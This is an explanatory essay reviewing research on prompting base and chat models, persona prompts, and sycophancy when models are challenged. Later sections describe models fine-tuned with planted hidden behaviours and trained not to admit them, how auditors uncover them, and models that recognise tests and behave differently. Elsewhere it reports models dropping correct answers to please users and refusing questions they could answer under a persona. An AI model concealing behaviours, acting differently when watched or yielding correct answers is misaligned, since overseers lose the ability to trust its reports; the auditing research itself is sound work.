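Here x is the prompt, y the continuation and a the kind of author who might have written it. Suppose careful authors would finish a program correctly 90% of the time and careless ones 40%. If the prompt makes a careful author 80% likely, the chance of a correct program is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. If mistakes in the prompt make a careful author only 20% likely, the chance of a correct program drops to 50%. This can happen without the model having an explicit list of authors, as long as it has learned that bad code tends to come with more bad code.

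*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested this on Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code. The researchers wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as a count that is off by one, to 30 HumanEval problems. They gave Codex 158 HumanEval problems, each preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or none. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

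The bugs were in other problems, so they didn't make the new problem any harder. The researchers thought confusion from the strange input was unlikely to matter much, since public code contains plenty of such errors. The gap grew with model size, which also fits the mixture account if larger models are better at picking up signs of quality.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, found an even larger effect. One potential bug in the code to be completed cut the pass rate of CodeGen-2B, another code model, by more than half. But this is weaker evidence about carelessness, because the model had to work around the bug to produce a correct program.

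### Base models against their chat versions

A good prompt might be enough to make a base model act as an assistant without post-training. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens. It contains a general description of a helpful assistant and three sample questions with polished answers. Each answer has a warm tone, lists its points and ends with a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the resulting answers to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

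With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its instruction-tuned version. Llama-2-70B scored 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above its chat version's 4.67. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its chat version. Much of the gain came from the style of the examples, since Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 with ordinary examples that lacked URIAL's polish.

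Lin and colleagues also ran the base Llama-2-7B on the chat version's answers, one token at a time. At 77.7% of positions, the base model's most probable next token was the one the chat model had produced. Most of the differences were in stylistic words and near the start of the answer, much as Wang and colleagues later found for reasoning cues. But each prediction was based on the chat model's text up to that point, so the figure doesn't mean that the base model would have written 77.7% of the answer by itself.

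Zhao and colleagues tried URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, which follows each request with a second one in the same conversation.

| Model | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 with URIAL | 7.49 | 5.86 |
| Its instruction-tuned version | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B with URIAL | 7.71 | 5.09 |
| Its instruction-tuned version | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 base model with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
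| GPT-4, March 2023 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL's success on Mistral-7B did not carry over to the stronger models. Scores suffered most on the second request in a conversation, probably because each of URIAL's examples contains only one exchange. Extending the examples to two exchanges raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the second request from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below its tuned version's 7.73. Some of the improvement credited to the prompt also came from the decoding settings. With zero temperature and a repetition penalty, a later Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

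The comparison is closer on problems with a checkable answer. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models by pass@20, the share of problems solved at least once in 20 attempts. On school arithmetic without examples, the base Llama3-70B solved 91% and its tuned version about 58%. With eight worked examples, the scores were 95% and 92%.

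I would not put much weight on the first gap, if only because the two kinds of model generated their answers differently.

The base models started answers with each of the most probable first tokens in turn, while the tuned models sampled in the usual way. This probably favoured the base models, because a good opening can matter a lot. On a set of clinical calculations, the base version of Kimi-K2, a very large open model, scored 76% against the tuned version's 70%, but DeepSeek-V3.1's base version scored 63% against its tuned version's 66%. Some of these figures look unreliable, because two unrelated 3-billion-parameter base models have identical scores in six of the seven clinical categories.

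Base models have a clearer advantage at predicting what people will do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how much probability each model gave to the participants' real responses. Post-trained models predicted these responses less well than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, however, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Transcripts suit base models, but the result also held with other prompt formats.

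Describing the author in the prompt can do little to improve predictions. In the same study, adding a participant's age, nationality and similar details barely improved predictions of that person's responses. Further training can improve predictions, and a model fine-tuned on human responses predicted responses in new experiments better than its base version did. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning on people's written answers made a model's answers more human-like, while prompts that asked for an ordinary forum user's style had smaller or less consistent effects.

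### Base models as agents

Base models have done worst on long tasks with tools. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold on 195 tasks, including programming, server repair and web research. The base model succeeded on 5% of them, and the version from June 2023 on 30%. METR added a demonstration of an agent at work to the base model's prompt, but spent only "a day or two" improving it and thought better results were likely. It also left out some groups of tasks on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent never succeeded, which may have widened the gap.

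The LessWrong post *Run evals on base models too* argues that RLHF can teach a model to stop showing an ability without removing it. Its example is a chess program that trainers reward for putting up a good fight and punish for winning. A test would show a weak player, even though the program must be strong to lose convincingly. Testing the base model as well would be a precaution against this.

One commenter replied that developers train models to be good at software and agent work, so RLHF is unlikely to hide those abilities. For weapons or cybercrime, where a trained model might refuse or hold back, the commenter preferred to test a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to do its best at every request. The post's author agreed that such a model would outscore the base model, but worried about creating it. Another commenter defended base models because a prompt can match the format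 of their training data. Most chess games in that data are in a standard notation for moves, so a prompt in that notation should bring out more chess ability than a conversation would.

METR's 5% is only a lower bound, because, as Gwern points out, prompting can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. But the objection about format is much stronger for chess than for agent work. The web contains millions of chess games in standard notation, but when OpenAI trained GPT-4, the web probably contained few complete records of an agent using a command line. For agent tasks, a helpful-only model seems the better test, with the base model as an easy additional check.

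Newer base models have been trained on such records. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from Yandex, describes a final stage of base training on 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agent data. Adding tool use at this stage improved the model's agent scores after fine-tuning. Yandex still fine-tuned all the base models on the same agent data before testing them as agents, rather than relying on prompts. This makes the comparison fairer, but does not show how well a base model could do with a prompt alone.

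### Newer base models need different prompts

Yandex's tests also show that base models no longer share one best prompt format. One test used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that require an algorithm. The table gives the percentage solved in one attempt, with and without a worked example that included its reasoning.

| Base model | One worked example | No example |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
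| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1 | close to 0 |

The first three models are practically tied when given an example but up to 26 points apart without one, and DeepSeek's model almost never succeeds without an example. The sampling settings also changed between the two columns, so the example may not explain the whole difference.

On MATH-500, longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised scores, though the gain varied by model. On harder problems, Yandex found that examples could limit how long a model reasoned, so it left them out and reported pass@8 or pass@32.

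## Does giving a chat model a persona improve its answers?

A prompt for a base model has to suggest that someone competent is writing. Instruction tuning and RLHF make this mostly unnecessary, because they train the model to answer almost any request as a competent assistant would. Many people still begin with a persona prompt such as "You are an expert chemist".

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, compares models with and without this training. Labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3.

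A common way to turn such preferences into scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the quality scores of the two models. An 85% preference corresponds to a lead of 1.73 on this scale, and a 71% preference to a lead of 0.90. By this rough measure, a few-shot prompt closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Labelers judged helpfulness and obedience as well as correctness, so the gap reflects more than ability.

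In the last section's mixture of authors, careful ones succeed 90% of the time and careless ones 40%. If post-training has already made a careful author 97% likely, a persona that raises this to 99% increases the success rate by one percentage point, but a persona that lowers it to 50% reduces the success rate by more than 23 points. This suggests that expert personas should do little for a chat model's accuracy, while ignorant ones could reduce it substantially.

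### Early gains from role-play

The best early evidence for personas came from tests on ChatGPT. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) gave the model a role and a reply in that role before asking the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and includes a step-by-step instruction for comparison. AQuA contains algebra problems, and CSQA contains common-sense questions. The other tasks are joining the last letters of several words, tracking objects as people swap them, and working out whether a coin is still heads up.

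| Prompt | AQuA | CSQA | Last letters | Objects | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 53.5 | 74.5 | 23.8 | 38.7 | 55.2 |
| "Think step by step" | 53.9 | 68.8 | 53.2 | 73.5 | 98.8 |
| Role-play | 63.8 | 77.2 | 84.2 | 67.7 | 89.4 |

These gains are large, but the role itself may not have caused most of them. Role-play helped most on the last three tasks, where the step-by-step instruction also helped most, so it may have worked partly by getting ChatGPT to write out its reasoning. This doesn't explain the 10-point gain on algebra, where the instruction barely helped. On the last-letters task, the role prompts also did more than assign a role. One told the model it was an excellent teacher whose students were learning to make a new word from the last letters of several words, which explained the task a second time. Role-play's 31-point lead over the step-by-step instruction on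 this task fell to about 3 points when each method took a majority vote over several replies.

### Expert personas on exam questions

Larger tests on factual questions have mostly found no benefit. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 personas on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. They used nine instruction-tuned models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Of the personas, 112 were occupations and the rest were roles such as mother, friend or boss.

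None of the 162 personas did significantly better than using no persona. Most had no significant effect, some lowered accuracy, and on two of the Qwen2.5 models none had a significant effect. Accuracy was less than half a percentage point higher (a coefficient of 0.004) when the persona matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, than when it didn't.

Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose significantly when they chose the best persona for each question after seeing the results. With 162 personas to try, this would happen even if personas only added noise. If each one had an independent 2% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one, at least one would do so 96% of the time. To be useful, a persona has to be chosen in advance. The researchers tried several ways of predicting the best one, including trained classifiers, and most were barely better than picking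 at random.

Stronger models gave much the same result. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model answered each question 25 times under each of twelve prompt conditions: no persona, eight kinds of "world-class expert", and three personas with little knowledge.

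On GPQA, no expert persona reliably helped any model. The only significant gain, 9.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, came from the persona of a young child who "sometimes mixes things up". With around a hundred comparisons, two or three such gains could easily appear by chance. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained from all five experts tested, including 8.9 points from the engineer, while the other five models got no significant gain from any expert. Chance is a less convincing explanation when five experts help the same model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

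Personas with little knowledge did more harm, as the mixture account predicts. On GPQA, o4-mini was less accurate when given the persona of a layperson, a young child or a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". The toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. The models still had the same knowledge, so an evaluator who used such a persona would underestimate them.

The GPQA baseline had a mild persona of its own, because its system prompt called the model "a very intelligent assistant". The test therefore compares a specific expert persona with a generic one. This is a fair comparison for most chat products, which already have a default system prompt, but it can't show what happens with no role at all.

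### A large loss that may not be lost knowledge

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report a more negative result. They tested six open models with twelve personas. Eight were experts in areas such as writing or mathematics, and four were defined by behaviour, such as a safety monitor. The table shows how five of the models scored with no added persona and with the persona that matched each question. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and MT-Bench, again graded from 1 to 10, has 80. The last column gives the share of harmful requests each model refused, averaged over three safety tests. The R1 models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

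| Model | MMLU, % correct | MT-Bench | Harmful requests refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 → 58.4 | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5 → 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 → 69.0 | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3 → 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 → 46.3 | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9 → 62.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1 → 50.5 | 6.51 → 6.73 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6 → 34.4 | 6.78 → 6.73 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Adding a persona lowered MMLU accuracy in all five models, and longer personas lowered it more. In one comparison, a persona of about five tokens reduced accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and one of about 150 tokens reduced it to 66.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts.

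On MMLU, the software showed each model five solved questions, then compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token instead of having the model write an answer. With a persona that described only a capable and helpful assistant, Llama's score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. The same persona lowered its score on the "other" subjects only from 74.2% to 68.0%. A model that had forgotten all its social science would still get about 25% by guessing, so the persona probably caused the largest losses by disturbing the choice of letter, perhaps by making one letter more likely whatever the question.

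The losses of 1 to 3 points in three of the other models are easier to believe, but they still conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that 162 short personas had no significant effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Differences in the prompt format or the scoring could explain the conflict. Neither study gives any reason to expect an expert persona to raise the score.

### Separating a persona from its wording

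Rewording a prompt can change a model's score even when the meaning stays the same. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) controls for this with a group of personas that GPT-4 wrote as paraphrases of "helpful assistant". Since the paraphrases mean roughly the same thing, differences between their scores show how sensitive the model is to wording. An expert persona has to improve the score by more than those differences before the improvement can be attributed to the expertise.

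The position of the persona can matter too. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), one model scored 51.8% on OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions, when the prompt told it to be a physicist before asking the question, and 39.0% when the role came after the question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model did better with the role after the question, scoring 73.0% against 71.1%. A study that tests only one position could therefore report a gain or a loss that the other position would reverse.

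A prompt can also describe the person asking. Zheng and colleagues found that "You are talking to a lawyer" gave slightly better accuracy than "You are a lawyer". *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested six models on five sets of questions and found much larger effects from descriptions of the user. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, describing a user with an unrelated background reduced a model's accuracy by up to 55% of its original value, which would take a score of 60% down to 27%. Describing a user whose background fitted the question raised accuracy for almost all the models.

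### Tone and format

Personas have a clearer effect on how an answer reads. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The prompts gave it no role, a simple expert label, or a detailed role picked from a set of 38 by one of two methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 and was not shown which prompt had produced them.

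| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Average of all six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| Simple expert label | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role, chosen by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost equal because the detailed role gained about as much in depth and safety as it lost in clarity. Depth rose by 0.54 standard deviations, a moderate effect, while accuracy hardly changed. Answers with detailed roles were longer and often contained more caveats and specialist terms, partly because the researchers wrote the roles to encourage professional terminology. The grader was a language model, and such graders tend to favour long answers, so the gain in depth may partly reflect length.

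Whether this trade is worth making depends on the question. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, answers averaged 4.40 with the detailed role and 4.38 with no role. On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates lower inflation, they averaged 4.32 with the detailed role and 4.44 with no role. Someone with chest pain may well want a doctor's caution, but caveats and jargon make a short explanation harder to follow.

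Hu and colleagues' MT-Bench results match their paper's title less closely. In one example, a writing persona improved an email to a supervisor by adding a subject line and specific points for feedback, which raised its grade from 7 to 9. Over the whole test, though, matched personas raised Llama's score a little, left Qwen's unchanged and lowered Mistral's by 1.6 points. The gains in single categories, such as 0.65 points for extracting information from text, are each based on only ten requests, and many of the scores have errors of about 0.3 to 0.5 points. We can fairly safely conclude that personas change the style of an answer, but not that graders will usually prefer the new style.

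### Willingness to answer

A persona can also affect whether the model answers at all. When Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the persona of a safety monitor, it refused 70.9% of the attacks in JailbreakBench, up from 53.2%. The test used 79 attacks, so the difference is about 14 refusals. A five-token version of the persona, "You are a safety monitor", produced about half the increase.

A persona can also cause refusals when it isn't meant as a safety measure. When Basil and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in an unrelated field, it refused an average of 10.6 out of 25 attempts at each question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. Suppose a model would answer 70% of the questions correctly if it tried them all. If it refuses 42% of the time and the grader counts refusals as errors, it scores about 40%. The drop looks like a loss of knowledge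 unless the evaluator reports refusals separately.

### How the effect varies with training

Hu and colleagues argue that a persona can only strengthen behaviour the model learned in training. Their best evidence is the two R1 models, which refused essentially no harmful requests with or without a persona. They attribute this to training on reasoning examples that contained no refusals, which erased the earlier safety training and left no refusal behaviour for a safety monitor persona to strengthen.

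On MT-Bench, every persona tended to raise the R1 models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, the subjects that dominated their training. Matching the persona to the task made little difference. Hu and colleagues think that a longer prompt of any kind triggered the reasoning these models had learned. If so, the benefit doesn't come from the persona's expertise, and a paragraph of irrelevant text might work just as well. Overall scores changed little, with one model's rising by about 0.2 points and the other's falling slightly.

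Among the three instruction-tuned models, sensitivity seems to increase with training on system prompts. Mistral, which has no default system prompt, lost the least on MMLU and gained the fewest refusals. Llama, which the researchers consider the most heavily trained to follow system prompts, changed the most on both measures. Llama also lost 4.4 points on MMLU when its default system prompt was replaced with an empty one, while Qwen lost only 0.4. The three models come from different developers, and other differences between them could explain the pattern, but it fits the evidence on chat templates, where models did best in the format they had been trained on.

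Training a model for reasoning doesn't appear to make expert personas more likely to improve its accuracy. Two of the models in the Wharton report, o3-mini and o4-mini, are reasoning models, and no expert persona significantly improved either model's score on either test. All the models in these persona studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the newest ones.

### What developers recommend now

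Basil and colleagues point out that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended giving models roles, including "world-class" ones. Some users had come to regard the practice as outdated by 2026, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* again suggests starting complex prompts with a role. One or two sentences describe the model's "function, context, and job", followed by personality, goal and success criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* treated this as a reversal. The guide is more modest, and warns developers not to use personality to make up for unclear goals or missing instructions.

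OpenAI's newer guides differ on whether to give the model a role. *Using GPT-5.6* has no role template and calls labels such as "friendly" ambiguous. It recommends describing the writing choices instead, such as when to acknowledge a problem or offer reassurance. *Using GPT-6* has sample prompts for initiative, writing style and testing, but none that gives the model an expert role. *Prompt engineering*, a general guide that uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples, still puts a section called "Identity" first and advises developers to define the agent's role in coding tasks.

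Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, also still recommends giving the model a role. It says that a role in the system prompt "focuses Claude's behavior and tone" and that a single sentence makes a difference. It doesn't claim that a role makes answers more accurate, and neither company's guide gives test results to support its advice on roles.

This advice conflicts less with the research than it seems to, because the studies mostly tested labels of expertise on exam questions, while the guides mostly describe jobs in a product. For the faulty median function, "You are a world-class Python developer" gives a chat model almost no new information. "You review code for first-year students who know loops but not libraries" specifies who will read the answer and which corrections they could understand. The second prompt should make the explanation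 more useful to the students, though it may not make the model better at finding the error.

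## What happens when a model is questioned as an examiner would?

An examiner who wants to know whether a model can find an error asks it a direct question, states how many marks each part is worth, and keeps asking questions after the first reply. The examiner doesn't need to give the model a role. Auditors, who want to know whether a model behaves as its developer intended, work in much the same way. For the faulty median function, the steps could look like this.

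| Step | What the examiner asks | What the reply can show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What is wrong with this function? | Whether the model finds the error |
| Stated criteria | One mark for the error, two for a corrected version | Whether it does both parts when both count |
| Follow-up | What does the function return for [1, 2, 3, 4], and what should it return? | Whether it can apply its own diagnosis |
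| Challenge | I don't think that's right. Are you sure? | Whether it keeps a right answer and repairs a wrong one |
| Rewording | A colleague says this function finds the median of any list. Is that true? | Whether the answer depends on the wording |

The function returns 3 for that list but should return 2.5. A model that has learned a stock phrase about even-length lists could earn the first mark and still get the follow-up wrong.

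Exam-style questions suit post-trained models because raters, reward models or automatic checkers scored their replies during training. Ordinary prompts often don't specify what counts as a good answer, so including a mark scheme removes some guesswork. A base model wasn't trained this way and may write the next exam question instead of answering the first.

The same training can distort the answers. A rater often can't check the facts in a reply, but can easily see whether it responds graciously to an objection. If raters prefer replies that concede, training makes the model more likely to concede after any objection, including a mistaken one. A challenge then tests both the model's knowledge and its habit of agreeing.

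### "Are you sure?"

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma's group and Philippe Laban's group each published tests in which they objected to chat models' answers without adding new information. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this and other early work, models dropped a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording. Researchers call this sycophancy, and Sharma's group traced it to training on human preferences, which favoured agreement. In 2025, Kim and Khashabi found that naming a different answer was usually more likely to change a model's answer than expressing doubt alone. Hong and colleagues found that repeated objections overturned more answers.

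Preference training couldn't be the whole explanation, because Perez and colleagues had found in 2022 that large base models already agreed with opinions in the prompt. To find out where the behaviour begins, Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, covering the base model and each available stage of post-training. Most tests used multiple-choice questions, where the probability of each answer letter is easy to read, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

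They separated how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a claim moves it:

gap = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the claim − gap after it

The suggested answer can replace the model's first choice only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 90% and B 5%, so the gap in log-probability is about 2.9. A claim that B is correct, with a push of 2, leaves A ahead. If the model had started at 60% for A and 30% for B, the gap would be 0.7, and the same push would make B the answer. Post-training widened the gap between a model's first and second choices by a factor of about 2 to 20, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. A chat model can therefore change fewer answers than its base model even when the push is the same size.

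When the claim came before the question, base models were already more likely to give the claimed answer, and a professor's claim had a larger effect than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of the effect came from the letter's appearance in the prompt, so an examiner who asks "Is it B?" makes B a more likely answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't recommend B, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

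When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, the base models mostly kept their answers and dropped almost none of their firmest ones. The released chat models dropped more than half of their least firm correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of firmness.

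Naming an alternative had a larger effect. If the user replied "I think the answer is X", the post-trained models switched to X on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Putting the same sentence before the question changed only 12% to 52% of answers. OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, changed all of its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5's chat version changed only about a quarter. This behaviour evidently depends on the training recipe. It doesn't come from RLHF alone, since one model family switched most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training, while OLMo-2 switched more after every stage.

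The claim about base models is less secure than the rest. OLMo-2's base model is missing from the comparison because it stopped answering with a letter after the objection, and Yao and colleagues cite research in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave in about half the time. All their figures also come from models that had to answer immediately, without reconsidering in writing.

### Room to reconsider

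That restriction matters. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, recorded their immediate answers, and objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model then wrote a reply of limited length before giving a final letter. The ARC questions in the table are about school science.

| Model and test | Reply limit, tokens | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, points |
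|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

The two OLMo-2 changes could be due to chance. With a longer limit, the Qwen models made many more corrections, while the number of right answers they dropped changed much less.

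Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a is the original accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it drops, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Challenging a model raises its accuracy when its original accuracy, a, is less than c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. Its original accuracy on MMLU was 66%, so the challenge helped. OLMo-2 had a threshold of 74% on ARC and an original accuracy of 77%, so its accuracy fell slightly.

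The gains may have little to do with the challenge itself. The model gave its first answer as a single letter with no reasoning, but could reason for up to 1,024 tokens before its second. Lee reports no comparison with a neutral request to think again under the same limit, which would show how much the objection added. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared challenges with simply asking again, on conversational questions. Empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones, and neither method corrected wrong answers. The two papers' results differ on whether challenges can correct mistakes, and the amount of reasoning allowed is a plausible cause.

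Small details of format can also hide the effect. OLMo-2 never changed an answer when Lee prefilled its second reply with "The answer is (", but it dropped a fifth of its correct answers when it could write freely. Yao and colleagues also took an immediate letter as this model's answer, and under nearly the same challenge it dropped more than half of its least firm answers.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a similar problem in SycEval, an existing sycophancy test. One of its challenges names a wrong answer before the model replies, while the one used after a reply names none and demands a "CONCISE response!!!" Comparing the two therefore can't separate the effect of a challenge's timing from that of its content. To address this, the paper tries versions of the later challenge that name a wrong answer, and others that drop the word "concise" or the exclamation marks. *Sycophantic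 Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that more aggressive challenges drew more agreement, so it averages over eleven, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately".

Writing out its reasoning doesn't always keep a model from giving the wrong final answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models through eight turns of pressure. The models that reasoned best most often failed by reasoning correctly to the end and then choosing the wrong letter. An examiner who marked only the letter would conclude that the model had lost the knowledge, even though its written reasoning contained the correct solution.

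A challenge is still useful if the examiner counts both the right answers a model drops and the wrong answers it corrects, as *Certainty robustness* (2026) proposes. Counting only the dropped answers would reward a model that never changes its answers. For example, Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it stopped dropping right answers, but this also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same.

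### Questioning models with planted behaviours

Unlike an examiner, an auditor looking for dishonest or biased behaviour usually has no answer key, so it is hard to know whether the questioning missed anything. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using models with known faults. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

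They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from demonstrations, conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour. Others learned through synthetic document fine-tuning, which used 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the assistant had supposedly shown the behaviour. The researchers then gave each model either weaker or stronger training not to admit the behaviour. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of this training make 56 models.

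The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could set the system prompt and question the target over several turns. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours. A run succeeded if any of the ten matched, which is a generous standard. Each combination of model and investigative tools had 16 runs.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Direct questions rarely produced a confession, but some behaviours appeared in ordinary replies. In 60 of 64 runs, the investigator detected that a model put animal welfare first. In one set of models trained on documents, it detected a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, because that bias appears only when someone asks about particular laws.

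Three other tools let the investigator change the format of the prompt by prefilling the target's reply, having the target continue raw text with no chat template, or having it write the user's side of the conversation. Offering these tools made almost no difference, partly because the investigator used them poorly. In two thirds of the runs where raw text was available, the investigator never tried it. When a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts for each tool, success rose to 58.0% with raw text, 53.2% with user turns and 51.6% with prefilling.

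How the model learned the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Raw text with varied prompts reached 86.6% on these models. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, investigators succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about 2 points. This difference fits how base models work, since a model trained on documents that describe its behaviour is likely to produce more such text when given the beginning of a document. A model trained on demonstrations has learned what to do in a conversation and may have no description to repeat.

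Pressing a model for honesty could backfire. When one tool altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, the success rate fell to 22.3% because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. A confession under pressure is therefore weak evidence, for the same reason that a changed answer is.

The percentages aren't a reliable guide to commercial models, because the main results come from one base model and narrow fine-tuning on one behaviour probably leaves clearer traces than a fault that developed over months of training. But the ranking of the tools depended so much on how the model was trained that an auditor who doesn't know how a fault arose can't know which kind of questioning will find it.

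### Models that recognise a test

A question that states how many marks it is worth is obviously a test. Auditors usually try to hide that they are testing a model, because they want to know how it behaves when it isn't being tested. A model that recognises the test anyway may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a measurement can therefore be too high or too low.

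The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses two measures of whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The first is how often the model mentions a test without prompting, and the second is how well it can tell test material from real use when asked. A model may do well on the second and never raise the subject by itself. AISI adds that some recognition may be unavoidable, because models probably don't yet do the high-stakes work that many of these tests imitate.

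Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to write about being in a test, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. The paper found few explicit mentions of testing in its own experiments, but treats that count as a lower bound because a model can recognise a test without saying so. If a model recognises tests often, the results can become unusable. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often.

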